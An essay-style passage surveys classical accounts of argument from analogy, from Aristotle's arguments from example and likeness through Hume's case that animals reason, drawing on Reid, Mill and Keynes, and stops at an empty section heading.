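# Classical accounts of analogical inference from Aristotle to Keynes

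## What is an argument from analogy?

In an argument from analogy, we infer that because two cases are alike in some respects, they are also alike in a further respect that we have observed in only one of them. Doctors, judges and scientists reason this way, usually because they cannot yet look directly at what they want to know about.

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid gave an example of an argument from analogy in *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785). Like the earth, the other planets orbit the sun, get their light from it and obey the same law of gravitation, and several of them spin on an axis or have moons. Reid concluded that it is "not unreasonable to think" that they too have living creatures.

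The earth is the source case here, the familiar case from which we reason. Each of the other planets is a target case, the less known case about which we draw a conclusion. Having inhabitants is the projected feature, the one we know in the source case and infer in the target case. The orbits, the sunlight and the gravitation are known resemblances. There are also known differences, and Reid mentioned in passing that the planets lie at different distances from the sun and take different times to go round it. Distance affects heat, and heat could easily matter to life, so anyone who lists only the resemblances leaves out something relevant that he knows. Nearly everything else about the planets was unknown in 1785 because nobody had been able to check it.

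### The general form

Write S for the source case, T for the target case and Q for the projected feature. The argument then runs:

1. S and T share certain features.
2. S also has the feature Q.
3. So T probably has Q.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives nearly the same form, but allows the conclusion to be "Q, or something similar to Q". This is sensible because Reid's conclusion requires only that Saturn have creatures of some kind, which may differ from those on Earth.

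Steps 1 and 2 can both be true while step 3 is false. If Q is "has exactly one moon", which is true of the earth, instead of "has inhabitants", the same three steps lead to the conclusion that Jupiter probably has exactly one moon. Astronomers had known since 1610 that it has at least four. This argument uses all of Reid's resemblances, and its fact about the earth is, if anything, more certain. If Reid's argument is any better, it must be because sunlight and a regular day are more relevant to life than to the number of moons, but the three steps don't include that relevance.

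The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers adding a counting rule to repair the form, but the rule is far too permissive. Suppose S and T have *n* known resemblances and some number of known differences. Under the rule, in the absence of reasons to think otherwise, we infer that T has Q with a degree of support *p* that is always greater than zero, rises with *n*, and falls as the number of differences grows. A single resemblance of any kind is therefore enough to give the conclusion some support.

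The counterexample comes from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. It compares the relation "has the same colour as" among swans with the relation "is congruent with" (for straight lines, has the same length as) among line segments. The two relations have the same logical structure. Everything stands in the relation to itself; if A stands in it to B, then B stands in it to A; and if A stands in it to B and B to C, then A stands in it to C. So swans and line segments do resemble each other. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups. By the rule, this fact lends some support to the idea that lines of the same length tend to gather in groups, which is absurd. We know in advance that the shared structure has nothing to do with gathering in groups, so the fact about swans should lend no support to the idea about lines.

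There is also no settled way to count resemblances, so a writer could make a list of them as long as he liked. Reid's list includes both going round the sun and obeying the law of gravitation, but these may be one resemblance stated twice, since the planets go round the sun largely because they obey that law.

Some philosophers have concluded that looking for a general rule is a mistake. John Norton, a philosopher of science, argues that no universal principle underlies all analogies, and that each good one rests on a particular fact about its subject matter, which people have to discover case by case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees that nobody has a rule, or even a plausible candidate, but says Norton's point still leaves room for criteria, meaning considerations that make an analogy better or worse without settling the matter by themselves. The classical authors mostly offer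 criteria of this kind.

### Deduction, induction and analogy

Unlike an argument from analogy, a deduction guarantees its conclusion if its premises are true. Aristotle defined a deduction as an argument whose conclusion "results of necessity" from what one has supposed, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Logic* treats this necessity as the core of his definition. For example, if every planet has inhabitants, and Mars is a planet, then Mars has inhabitants.

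Reid's argument becomes a deduction if we add the premise that whatever shares these features with the earth has inhabitants. Some modern theorists analyse analogies this way. The added premise makes the argument valid, but I doubt that it makes the conclusion more convincing, since the earth is the only evidence for that premise.

Induction from many cases draws its support from their number, but it doesn't guarantee its conclusion. People see many swans, all white, and conclude that all swans are white, when in fact some are black. An argument from analogy typically has only one source case, or a few. Reid could not survey the inhabited planets to find what they had in common, because he knew of only one, Earth.

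The number of cases does not quite mark the boundary between induction and analogy. In *A System of Logic* (1843), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill pointed out that all reasoning from experience has the basic form of an analogy. Even in the strictest induction, we conclude that because two things are alike in some ways, they are alike in another. For Mill, the difference is that in a complete induction, earlier comparisons have shown that the shared features always occur with the inferred one, whereas in an analogy nobody has shown this, and the shared features are merely not known to be irrelevant.

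On this view, an induction can rest on very few cases. Mill allowed that two could be enough: one in which a circumstance is present and an effect follows, and another that is identical except that the circumstance is missing and the effect does not follow. But a list of loose resemblances remains an analogy however long it is.

John Maynard Keynes, in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), drew the boundary between analogy and induction differently, within a single argument. In an example he took from David Hume, someone who has eaten many eggs expects the next one to taste like the others. Keynes wrote that this person argues from analogy in so far as he relies on the likeness of the eggs, and from what Keynes called pure induction in so far as he relies on how many he has eaten. The argument mixes the two, but every induction depends on some analogy, because nobody can count something as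 another instance without first judging that it is like the earlier ones. If that is right, a person cannot dismiss analogy as a loose and literary way of arguing without also giving up the rest of empirical science.

### Proportion and resemblance

The word "analogy" has changed its meaning. To the Greek mathematicians, *analogia* was a proportion of the form "A is to B as C is to D". When the terms are numbers, three of them determine the fourth, since D = (B × C) / A. If 2 is to 4 as 3 is to D, for example, then D is 6.

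The same pattern occurs outside arithmetic, without the formula. In one of Mill's examples, people who call a country that has sent out colonies the "mother country" mean that the colonies stand to it as children stand to their parents. From this likeness between the two relations, people have argued that colonies owe the mother country obedience or affection, though this fourth term cannot be calculated as it can in arithmetic.

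Mill's other example is more interesting because its argument might be a good one. The argument is that joint-stock companies do best under a committee that the interested parties choose, so a nation does best under an assembly that the people elect. It claims that parliament stands to the nation as the board stands to the company, since in both cases a few people manage affairs in which many others have an interest, even though a nation isn't otherwise much like a company, or a parliament much like a board. Mill thought such an argument need not be weak. If someone can show that this one relation is the main cause of good or bad administration, the argument is as strong as a rigorous induction. Otherwise the analogy remains unproved.

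In the later and wider sense, an analogy is any resemblance that supports an inference, whether or not it is a resemblance of relations. Mill reported that this was the more usual sense by his time, and it is the sense that fits Reid's argument about the planets. Hume and Keynes also write about resemblance in general.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aristotle uses the term *analogia* but never discusses analogical arguments under that name. He discusses them under two other names. The argument from example (*paradeigma*) moves from one or a few known cases to a similar one by way of a general statement. The argument from likeness (*homoiotes*), used in debates, moves from case to case without requiring the opponent to grant any general rule.

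### Probable, or worth investigating

One possible conclusion of an argument from analogy is that T probably has Q. Reid claimed "some probability" for his conclusion but did not say how much. Mill held that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant makes the conclusion at least a little more probable.

Keynes insisted that an argument from analogy asserts only a probability relative to certain evidence, so it may have been reasonable even if its conclusion turns out false. Nobody has confirmed life on any of Reid's planets, but by Keynes's standard that does not show that Reid reasoned badly. To judge his reasoning, one has to ask how strongly what he knew in 1785 supported his conclusion.

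The other possible conclusion is that the claim deserves investigation. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve particulars in which lightning agrees with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, among them the colour of the light, the crooked path, the noise and the smell of sulphur. Pointed metal attracts the electrical fluid, so Franklin thought it probable that pointed metal attracts lightning too, and he called for a test: "Let the experiment be made." Similarly, in 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann gave mice meperidine, then a new compound, and saw their tails curl into an S, which until then people had seen only with morphine. He guessed that meperidine might kill pain as morphine does. The guess might have been wrong, but it was a reason to test the compound for that effect, and tests on animals and eventually on people bore it out.

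Whether a conjecture is worth investigating doesn't depend only on how likely it is to be true. A conjecture with one chance in twenty of being true is well worth investigating if the experiment takes an afternoon and a success would save lives, though nobody should believe it. Another conjecture may be more likely true than false and still not be worth investigating, because no available observation bears on it. Mill thought that faint analogies about the moon and planets, which nobody could then test, were little more than exercise for the imagination, but that an equally faint analogy might be of the greatest benefit to science if it led somebody to do an experiment.

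Sometimes an author uses an analogy to argue both that an idea is likely and that it is worth investigating. Charles Darwin, in a letter of 1860, wrote that the analogy with the breeding of domestic animals and plants, together with what was known of variation and the struggle for existence, made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree", and that he might therefore test whether it explained a large number of facts. Some scholars dispute that he actually reasoned this way. Arguing for both conclusions is fine as long as they stay separate, but it is a mistake to show only that an idea is worth investigating and then treat it as likely.

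### Five authors and three questions

Aristotle (384–322 BC) discussed the argument from example in the *Prior Analytics* and the *Rhetoric*, and the argument from likeness in the *Topics*. The other four wrote some two thousand years later. David Hume (1711–1776) published *A Treatise of Human Nature* in 1739–40 and the work now known as *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* in 1748; his *Dialogues concerning Natural Religion* appeared in 1779, after his death. Thomas Reid (1710–1796) published the *Essays* in 1785, and Mill (1806–1873) published *A System of Logic* in 1843. Keynes's *Treatise* appeared in 1921, but much of it was older. In *Critical Notices*, the philosopher C. D. Broad (1922) recalled going over the proofs of the early parts with Keynes and Bertrand Russell in the summer of 1914, until Keynes left for London to advise the authorities on the foreign exchanges.

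Keynes, who had read Hume and Mill closely, counted analogies among inductive arguments. He began by asking what distinguishes such arguments, what seems to make them strong, and what grounds we have for thinking them rational at all. The same questions suit all five authors' accounts of analogy.

Whether an analogy depends on a general rule is partly a matter of description, but the answer affects how a critic can respond. A critic can attack the rule if the analogy implicitly relies on one, but otherwise has to attack the likeness between the cases. Sensible criteria for judging an analogy can also conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the logician Susan Stebbing found Reid's argument about the planets "not unplausible" because it concludes so little, whereas Mill seems to have given it almost no weight because we know so little about the planets.

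The third question is the hardest, and Keynes thought it the most fundamental. A list of every feature that leads people to trust an analogy would not show that they are right to trust it, because it would not explain why things that are alike in the ways we have noticed should be alike in the ways we have not. Keynes described it as an instinctive principle that "likeness breeds the expectation of likeness", and an instinct may be mistaken. He also thought that Mill, like Francis Bacon before him, had damaged his theory by failing to separate the tasks of helping scientists, analysing what they do, and justifying it.

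## How does Aristotle's argument from example work?

In *Prior Analytics*, Aristotle explains the argument from example (*paradeigma*) using a speaker who wants to convince the Athenians that fighting Thebes, their neighbour to the north, would be bad. The speaker reminds them that the Thebans suffered for going to war with their own neighbours, the Phocians.

That war was recent. The Phocians seized the sanctuary at Delphi in 356 BC and spent its treasure on mercenaries. Philip II of Macedon ended the war in 346, at the Thebans' request. Robin Smith, in his notes to Aristotle's *Prior Analytics* (1989), says the passage mentioning the war is one of the few in the *Analytics* for which scholars have suggested a definite date, some time after 353 BC.

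### The step up and the step down

Aristotle gives each of his four terms a letter. A is evil, B is making war against neighbours, C is Athens against Thebes, and D is Thebes against Phocis. So D is the source case, C is the target case, A is the projected feature, and B is what the two wars have in common. The argument runs:

1. The war of Thebes against Phocis was a war against neighbours (D is B).
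2. That war was an evil for the Thebans (D is A).
3. So war against neighbours is an evil (B is A).
4. A war of Athens against Thebes would be a war against neighbours (C is B).
5. So it would be an evil for the Athenians (C is A).

The step from lines 3 and 4 to line 5 is an ordinary deduction. Only the step to line 3, from a single war to a rule about wars, is risky. Strictly, lines 1 and 2 show only that some war against neighbours was an evil. A dictionary of argumentation from the French research laboratory ICAR gives a parallel example, in which we can infer from one blue butterfly that some butterflies are blue, but not that all are.

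One war also fits many rules. The war against Phocis was a war against neighbours, but also against people who could pay mercenaries out of a temple treasury. If the treasury was what ruined the Thebans, the Athenians had less to worry about, because Thebes had no such treasury. Aristotle's scheme shows where the shared feature B goes in the argument, but not how to choose the right one.

Aristotle names two differences between argument from example and induction. He describes induction as drawing on all the particular cases and stopping once it reaches the rule. An argument from example draws on one or a few cases, then applies the rule to a new case.

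Aristotle's example of induction, in the chapter before, concerns animals without bile. Men, horses and mules are long-lived, and they are all the bileless animals, so bileless animals are long-lived. If the list is complete, the conclusion is certain. Smith suggests that a complete list may mean every kind of bileless animal rather than every individual, which would make the survey a reasonable requirement.

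Induction from a complete list of cases would be useless to the Athenians, because a complete list of wars between neighbours would have to include the war with Thebes, which they haven't fought yet. Anyone who argues from past cases to a future one has to work from an incomplete list. Smith points out that the step from examples to a general rule in the argument from example is closer to what people now call induction than to the exhaustive procedure Aristotle called induction.

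### Examples in speeches

The argument from example is best suited to speeches to people who have to decide something. In *Rhetoric*, Aristotle imagines a speaker who warns his fellow citizens that Dionysius, the future ruler of Syracuse, is asking for a bodyguard as part of a scheme to make himself a despot. The speaker's examples are Peisistratus, who asked for a bodyguard at Athens and made himself despot once he had it, and Theagenes, who did the same at Megara.

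The argument about the bodyguard is better than the one about Thebes, partly because it has an extra source case. It is also easy to see how a bodyguard would help someone seize a city, because he would need armed men who answer to him personally. Aristotle doesn't explain why wars against neighbours should go badly, though one possible explanation is that a neighbouring enemy can go on taking revenge for years.

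The argument is weakest in its choice of cases. A speaker who wants to alarm the assembly will mention Peisistratus and Theagenes and leave out any politician who asked for guards because his life was in danger. Unless the citizens have some idea how many harmless requests there have been, they can't judge how suspicious the current one is.

Later in the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle divides examples into those taken from history and those the speaker invents, which are either parallels or fables.

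Aristotle's historical example in the *Rhetoric* concerns the king of Persia. Darius and Xerxes each crossed to Greece only after seizing Egypt, so if the present king seizes Egypt he will cross too, and the Greeks must not let him seize it. Two invasions are too few to establish a law about Persian kings, but the ICAR dictionary treats them as enough to justify preparing for war. That seems right, since the Greeks had to do something, and preparing for an invasion that never comes usually does less harm than failing to prepare for one that does. If the present king was Artaxerxes III, as the date suggests, the prediction failed, because he retook Egypt in about 343 BC and never invaded Greece.

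To illustrate the made-up parallel, Aristotle borrows an argument of the kind Socrates used, that cities should not choose their officials by lot because nobody would choose athletes that way, or pick a steersman by lot from the crew instead of taking the man who knows how to steer. The speaker relies on the audience's own judgement about ships, which he expects them to extend to cities, so he needs no historical record.

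An Athenian democrat could reasonably reply that Athens filled most offices by lot but elected its generals. The Athenians therefore already agreed that a job needing rare skill should go to someone who has it, but they denied that the ordinary offices were such jobs. The steersman example gives the audience a plausible rule but leaves open whether it covers the officials in question.

Aristotle's example of a fable also involves a bodyguard. The people of Himera had made Phalaris military dictator and were about to give him a guard, so the poet Stesichorus told them about a horse that had a field to itself until a stag came and spoiled the grazing. The horse asked a man to help it take revenge. The man agreed, provided that the horse took a bridle and let him mount, and from then on the horse was his slave. Stesichorus said that the people of Himera had already taken the bridle when they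 made Phalaris dictator, and that they would be letting him mount if they gave him a bodyguard.

The fable of the horse makes its point faster than the list of tyrants does, but it isn't evidence, because no such horse existed. At most it helps the audience notice a pattern that they can then look for in real politics. Aristotle thought that fables were easier to supply because a speaker can invent them, but that historical cases were more useful to an assembly because the future mostly resembles the past.

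Aristotle also advised speakers on where to put examples, depending on what other arguments they have. The main one is the enthymeme, a deduction suited to public speaking, which usually starts from something the audience already accepts and often leaves a premise unsaid. As Moore (2016) notes in *The Psychagogic Work of Examples in Plato’s Statesman*, Aristotle lets an example either support an enthymeme or stand in for one when the speaker has none. If the examples come first, they look like an induction, and the speaker needs several. If an example comes after the enthymemes, it works like a witness, and one is enough, because even a single honest witness is useful.

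### Does the argument need a general rule?

In the *Prior Analytics* Aristotle says that to prove the point about Thebes "we must assume that to fight against neighbours is an evil". A few lines later he describes the argument as reasoning "from part to part", a phrase he also uses in the *Rhetoric*. Scholars have disagreed since the 1960s about whether the argument passes through a general rule or goes directly from one case to the other.

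William Benoit thinks Aristotle's argument from example always relies on a rule. He reads Aristotle's phrase "part to part" as shorthand for a move from part to whole and from whole to part, and the rule remains part of the argument even if the speaker leaves it unsaid. Gerard Hauser, whose 1968 article began the debate, takes the phrase literally. He thinks the listener recognises one case in the other without putting any principle into words.

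Üstünel Keyinci's *Aristoteles'in Paradeigma Anlayışı ve Cicero'nun Retorikteki Kullanımına Etkisi* (2014), a study of example in Aristotle and Cicero, shows that Benoit and Hauser both appeal to the passage about Thebes. Benoit points to the rule that Aristotle says we must assume. Hauser points to the words "part to part" and to Aristotle's account of thought and memory, in which the mind groups like things with like. Hauser grants that a formally complete version of the argument would need the rule, but objects that Aristotle did not think formal completeness essential in a speech.

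The textual evidence favours Benoit. Even in the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle adds that the tyrants all come under one general principle, that a man who asks for a bodyguard is scheming to become a despot. He also says there that arguments from example start from one or more similar cases, "arrive at a general proposition", and then argue down to a particular one. Paul Bartha, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on analogy, also treats the rule as essential. He analyses the argument as an induction from a single case followed by a deduction, but says it could equally be read as a pure deduction with the rule as a hidden premise.

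Hauser may still be right about what goes on in the audience. An Athenian who hears that Dionysius wants a bodyguard can think of Peisistratus at once and be afraid, without having formed any opinion about bodyguards in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric* describes the example as going from one particular to a similar one when both fall under the same genus. This description suits either reading, since an audience can see that two cases are of the same kind without being able to say what the kind is.

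Usually, though, the speaker has already said what kind it is. In a passage that Moore quotes, Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca observe that the words describing the first case work as an unstated rule for getting to the second. Someone who calls the Phocian war "a war against neighbours" has picked out the feature that is supposed to matter, and the audience will look for it in the war with Thebes. Macagno, Walton and Tindale, in *Analogical Arguments*, similarly say that the speaker uses the example to propose a category the audience has not yet accepted. They quote a version by the medieval logician Peter of Spain: it is bad for the people of León to fight the people of Astorga, and therefore bad for the people of Astorga to fight the people of Zamora. Peter states no rule, but a reader has to know that these are neighbouring cities to see why the conclusion should follow.

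The dispute affects how an opponent can answer the argument. In the sixth century BC the Athenians won the island of Salamis in a war with their neighbours in Megara. If the speaker needs the rule that war against neighbours is always an evil, the war over Salamis is a counterexample. If he is only comparing two wars, his opponent must also show that a war with Thebes would be more like the war over Salamis than like the war against Phocis. The speaker's best defence is probably to weaken the rule and say that wars against neighbours usually turn out badly. This fits Aristotle's view that most premises in public speaking hold only for the most part, but it makes the conclusion about Thebes only probable too.

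### Is the source case idle?

If the argument does need a rule, one objection is that the source case, the story about the Phocians, seems to contribute almost nothing. Athenians who already know that war against neighbours is an evil can work out without the story that they shouldn't fight Thebes. Those who don't know it have been given only one unhappy war as evidence, which is very little.

One example should change the audience's estimate only a little, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the Athenians think that either all wars against neighbours go badly or half of them do, and give the first possibility a probability of 10%. A bad war is twice as likely if all such wars go badly as if half do, so hearing that the war against the Phocians went badly should raise the 10% to about 18%. Their estimate that a war with Thebes would go badly rises from 55% to 59%. Four bad wars would raise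 the 10% to 64%, provided that the speaker had not picked them for being bad. This is a good reason to follow Aristotle's advice that a speaker who opens with examples should have several.

The same calculation suggests a first answer to the objection, which assumes that the audience either knows the rule or has no idea about it. Most audiences are in between. If the Athenians had been 50% sure of the rule, the Phocian war would have made them 67% sure, but if they had been 95% sure, it would have raised that only to 97%. So a single case adds most to the confidence of people who already have some reason to believe the rule but are not yet sure of it. A speaker who puts his example last, after his other arguments, is talking to people in roughly that position. This fits well with Smith's description of the example as a device for producing conviction in the general premise, since the example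 need not be the only such device.

Some single cases also convince people almost completely. Davies's *Analogy* (1985) describes an American student who crosses into East Berlin, where the border guard stamps his passport. He returns the next day, meets a different guard, and expects her to stamp it too. This is a sensible inference from one case. The student later boards a bus in Greece, notices that the first two passengers are speaking Italian, and infers that the next two are Italian. This inference is poor, although it rests on two cases.

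The difference is in what the student already knows. Border guards follow a common procedure, so either they all stamp passports or none of them do, and a single observation is enough to find out which. Nothing comparable makes the passengers on a bus share a nationality. (If it turned out to be a private Italian tour, as it does in a later twist of Davies's story, the inference would become a good one.)

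Davies and the computer scientist Stuart Russell turned this idea into a formal proposal in 1987. They called the missing premise a determination rule, meaning that one feature determines another. If two things agree in P, they also agree in Q, whatever Q turns out to be. For example, the type of border crossing determines what happens to a visitor's passport. The rule doesn't specify whether the guards stamp it, so the student still needs yesterday's case, but that one case and the rule are enough to deduce the conclusion about today.

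This solves the problem wherever people have a determination rule, but they also need evidence for the rule, and one stamped passport isn't enough. The solution doesn't help much with Thebes, because being neighbours doesn't by itself settle how a war will go. The outcome also depends on the size of the armies, on money and on who else joins in. A determination rule that listed all these things might be true, but then the Phocian war would no longer match the one the Athenians were considering.

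Another answer is that the source case helps people find the rule, even if it doesn't prove it. Davies raises this possibility but notes that the case then merely suggests a hypothesis, which needs support from somewhere else. This is only a small problem for Socrates's steersman example. Most people have never asked themselves when it is sensible to draw lots, but they know at once that it is a stupid way to choose a steersman. Once they ask why, they may find that they already believed the rule about skill.

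A single case can also refute a rule, and it does this much better than it can establish one. Davies says an argument by the philosopher Judith Thomson prompted his essay. She grants for the sake of argument that a fetus has the same right to life as an adult, and asks whether a woman who is pregnant because of rape may have an abortion. She describes a person who wakes up in a hospital bed attached to a famous violinist. Kidnappers have connected the two because the violinist needs to use someone else's kidneys for nine months, and he will die if the person disconnects him.

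Davies had thought that abortion cannot be permissible if the fetus has a right to life. After agreeing with Thomson that the person may disconnect the violinist, he no longer knew what to think. If he was right about the violinist, his old rule was false as it stood, because the violinist has a right to life too. It doesn't follow that abortion is permissible after rape, since there may be some other relevant difference between the two cases. But this one imaginary case is enough to require anyone who rejects that conclusion to say what the difference is.

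### Arguing from likeness

Aristotle presents his other kind of analogical argument, the argument from likeness, in the *Topics*, a handbook for a formal kind of debate. One person defends a thesis, and the other asks him questions and tries to refute him using his answers. The person answering can refuse to grant a premise, so the questioner has to choose carefully which premises to ask for.

Aristotle's main advice, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a questioner should try to get admissions by means of likeness, because such admissions are plausible and "the universal involved is less patent". His example is about contraries, such as health and sickness or black and white. Whoever knows one contrary knows the other, since a doctor who understands health also understands sickness. The questioner suggests that, in the same way, whoever can perceive one contrary can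 perceive the other, as sight perceives both black and white. He never asks his opponent to agree that all our faculties treat contraries alike, because the opponent might then look for an exception.

Aristotle recommends this kind of argument as a way of hiding the underlying generalisation from an opponent. Bartha thinks it is exactly the kind we want when we are unsure of the generalisation, and he may be right, but that is not Aristotle's reason. Aristotle says that the questioner does not secure "the universal under which all the like cases fall", which implies that there is one, and hiding it makes it harder to attack without making it more likely to be true.

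Elsewhere in the *Topics*, Aristotle has the questioner first get his opponent to agree that the disputed case will go the same way as a similar but easier one. The questioner can ask for this because people generally accept that what holds of one of several like things holds of the others. He then proves the easier case. The opponent must accept the same conclusion about the disputed case, though the argument does not bind anyone who never made the agreement.

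Macagno and colleagues explain that Aristotle distinguishes two places to look for likenesses. Things of the same genus, such as a man, a horse and a dog, are alike in the attributes they share. Things of different genera can be alike in their relations. For example, intellect is in the soul as sight is in the eye, and windlessness is in the air as calm is in the sea. This second kind of likeness is the Greek mathematicians' proportion without the numbers. Even here Aristotle tends to look for something general behind the likeness, noting that calm and windlessness are both kinds of rest.

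Aristotle counts any shared attribute as some degree of likeness, but he never says how much likeness a good argument needs. The historian of Greek science G. E. R. Lloyd found a clue in Aristotle's arguments about nature. According to Lloyd, whom Bartha follows, when Aristotle wants to justify an argument from likeness, he typically states a cause, sometimes a vague one, that operates in both cases.

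The best illustration is his explanation in the *Meteorology* of why the sea is salty. The poet and philosopher Empedocles had called the sea the sweat of the earth. Aristotle objected that this might suit a poem but explained nothing, because it left open why sweat is salty. Once he had an answer, he used the comparison himself. Whatever grows and comes to be naturally, he says, "always leaves a residue", an earthy stuff like what remains after burning. Body heat drives this residue out in sweat. A similar residue rises from the earth in a dry exhalation, mixes with the moist vapour that makes clouds, falls with the rain and collects in the sea.

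Once the cause is stated, the sea and a sweating man can differ in almost every other way, because the argument needs them to share only this one process. Unlike Empedocles's phrase, the cause also has consequences that people can check. If the salt comes down with the rain, some rain should taste salty, and Aristotle claimed that the rain brought by the south wind and the first rains of autumn do taste brackish.

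Aristotle was wrong about why the sea is salty. Most of the sea's salt comes from rock, which rain and rivers dissolve and carry to the sea, and from vents in the sea floor. Sweat is salty because the body makes it from the fluid part of the blood, which contains salt. Rain near a coast does contain a little salt, as Aristotle's theory requires, but the wind picks it up from the spray of an already salty sea.

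## Why did Hume think analogy shows that animals reason?

Hume concluded that animals reason because he saw that they act as we do when we reason, and he held that similar effects have similar causes. He then argued that since animals clearly don't reach their expectations by philosophical argument, we don't either. Both are arguments from analogy, and he thought every conclusion about facts we haven't observed is one too.

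### Conjunction and resemblance

When we see a flame, we expect heat. In *Of knowledge and probability*, the third part of the first book of the *Treatise*, Hume says that such an expectation needs a constant conjunction in past experience (flame and heat have always gone together) and a resemblance between the flame we see now and those we saw before. Someone who had never encountered fire could not tell from the look of a flame that it was hot.

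We could turn the inference from flame to heat into a proper argument if we knew that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Hume denies that we can prove this. We can imagine nature changing its course, so no demonstration rules it out. Nature's past regularity is evidence about the future only if we already assume that the future will resemble the past, which is the point at issue. He concludes that we move from the flame to the heat by custom, his word for a mental habit formed by repetition. Seeing the flame brings to mind an unusually lively idea of heat, and for Hume belief consists in that liveliness.

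Either the conjunction of cause and effect or the resemblance between cases can weaken without the other. If a drug has cured seventy out of a hundred patients who were just like the next one, the conjunction is imperfect but the resemblance is complete. If it has instead cured a hundred mice out of a hundred, the conjunction is perfect but the resemblance to the next patient is poor. Hume says that the second kind of probability arises from analogy, and that the belief weakens by degrees as the resemblance does. He compares this to a man used to eating pears and peaches who will make do with a melon.

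The doctor can count the cures, but he has no way to measure how closely a mouse resembles a patient. Hume says the reasoning becomes "proportionably" less firm, but he gives no unit for the proportion.

Hume also says an analogy keeps some force as long as any resemblance remains. As a rule for reasoning, this is nearly the counting rule that supported the absurd inference from swans to line segments. It is more believable as a description of how people think.

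### Blood and sap

Hume's best illustration of these degrees is the circulation of the blood. In the *Dialogues*, the sceptic Philo uses this example just before he attacks the comparison of the world with a machine. Since we know that blood circulates in human bodies, Philo says, we have no doubt that it circulates in Titius and Mævius (stock names, like John Smith). Its circulation in frogs and fishes gives us only a strong presumption that it circulates in people and other animals. The inference from blood circulating in animals to sap circulating in plants is much weaker, and those who drew it hastily turned out to be wrong.

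Linda Hall Library's *Stephen Hales* (2018) says that many people believed sap circulates until Hales, an English plant physiologist, found in experiments between 1723 and 1725 that it doesn't. According to the encyclopedia entry *Hales, Stephen*, Hales himself had thought, while studying blood pressure in dogs, that sap might move as blood does. The analogy led to a false conclusion but also to some very good experiments. Most of the water a plant's roots take up evaporates from its leaves, so little remains to flow back down.

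Overall likeness to us correctly suggests that circulation is more likely in a fish than in a tree, but it is only a rough guide. A fish is cold and scaly, and its heart has two chambers where ours has four, yet its blood still circulates. A tree has vessels full of fluid but no heart, and that difference matters more than all the others. Hume says in "Of the Reason of Animals", a section of the *Enquiry*, that proof of circulation in a frog or a fish makes a strong presumption that it occurs in all animals. This goes too far, because some animals, such as jellyfish and flatworms, have no blood to circulate, and jellyfish lack a heart just as trees do.

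Following Philo's own advice would have prevented the mistake. In the *Dialogues*, he says that careful reasoners know a change in size, position, age or surroundings may have unexpected consequences, so they require new experiments before concluding that it makes no difference.

### From people to animals and back

The *Treatise* has its own section on animals, and the argument there begins with us. Hume, in *Of the reason of animals*, reasons roughly as follows:

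1. When we adapt means to ends, to get pleasure or avoid pain, reason guides us.
2. Animals do similar things for similar ends, in millions of cases.
3. Similar effects have similar causes.
4. So reason guides animals too.

In Hume's analogy, people are the source case, animals are the target case, and reason is the projected feature. Hume was so sure of the resemblance that he thought the first action of the first animal we picked would be enough to show that animals reason. By "reason" he means only the ability to draw conclusions from experience. A dog infers from his master's tone of voice that his master is angry. In the *Enquiry*, an old greyhound leaves the tiring part of the chase to the younger dogs and waits where the hare will double back.

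Descartes had denied that animals reason. Mattey, in *Notes on Hume's Treatise*, explains that Descartes offered two tests, which he thought animals fail because they can't express thoughts in speech and can't solve problems in general, however well they perform particular tasks. Hume doesn't answer the point about speech in either section. He partly answers the point about problem-solving by noting that people can use rewards and punishments to teach animals actions contrary to their instincts. A dog also learns to answer to its name, which is an arbitrary sound. Such learning is more than a fixed set of special abilities would allow, though it is far from solving problems in general.

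The second half of the argument starts with the animals:

5. Animals' conclusions come from experience. If a beating follows one signal for a while and then another, the dog comes to fear the new signal.
6. Animals cannot argue that the cases they haven't observed must resemble those they have. If there is any such argument, even philosophers have trouble finding it.
7. So custom produces their conclusions.
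8. Our everyday conclusions from experience resemble theirs, so they have a similar cause.
9. So custom produces ours too.

Now animals are the source case and people are the target case. Fry (2016), in *Skeptical Influences on Hume’s View of Animal Reasoning*, uses this to argue that Hume probably did not take the argument from earlier sceptics such as Montaigne, Bayle and Sextus Empiricus, who drew conclusions about animals from their likeness to people. Hume does end by reasoning from animals to people, but his first four steps run in the same direction as the sceptics' arguments, and the rest of his argument depends on those steps.

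Hume needed the example of animals because people are sometimes persuaded by bad arguments. He had already argued that nobody can prove that nature is uniform, but a man might still expect heat from a flame because he has accepted a circular proof that the future will resemble the past. A dog keeps away from the fire without having accepted any proof. If its expectation is the same kind of thing as ours, then ours doesn't need a proof either.

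### The touchstone

Hume turned this into a general test for theories of the mind, which he called "a kind of touchstone". If people and animals share a mental operation, any explanation of it has to work for both. He complained that philosophers explained ordinary thinking by assuming a subtlety of thought beyond animals, children and "the common people".

A small child who has been burnt by a candle avoids the next one, though she has no opinion about the uniformity of nature. She therefore can't be remembering the burn, judging that nature is uniform, and deducing that this candle will burn her too. A philosopher could reason that way, but even he probably doesn't when he is near a candle.

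*Hume's Touchstone* (2010) reports that Hume's account of causal inference passes the test "with flying colors", because repeated experience affects animals just as he says it affects us. His account of our belief in lasting objects does less well. Later in the *Treatise*, he says that we fill the gaps between our perceptions by imagining an object that was there all along. A dog recognises its master after a day apart, but it's hard to believe that the dog does anything so elaborate.

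The touchstone applies only to operations that we share with animals, so it doesn't count against a complicated theory of how people do geometry. It also leaves room for people to reason much better than animals. *Hume on Animal Reason* (2003) examines how Hume can allow for such differences without giving either people or animals a capacity that the other lacks. Hume gives much of the answer in a long note in the *Enquiry*, where he explains why some people reason better than others and says that the difference between people and animals will then be easy to understand. Some people remember and observe more, follow a longer chain of consequences, or are better at separating the circumstance that matters from those that merely accompany it. Books and conversation add other people's experience to their own. These differences are compatible with what *Hume on Nonhuman Animals, Causal Reasoning,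 and General Thoughts* (2021) takes to be his basic claim, that people and other intelligent animals share one underlying psychological mechanism.

### Do similar actions need similar mechanisms?

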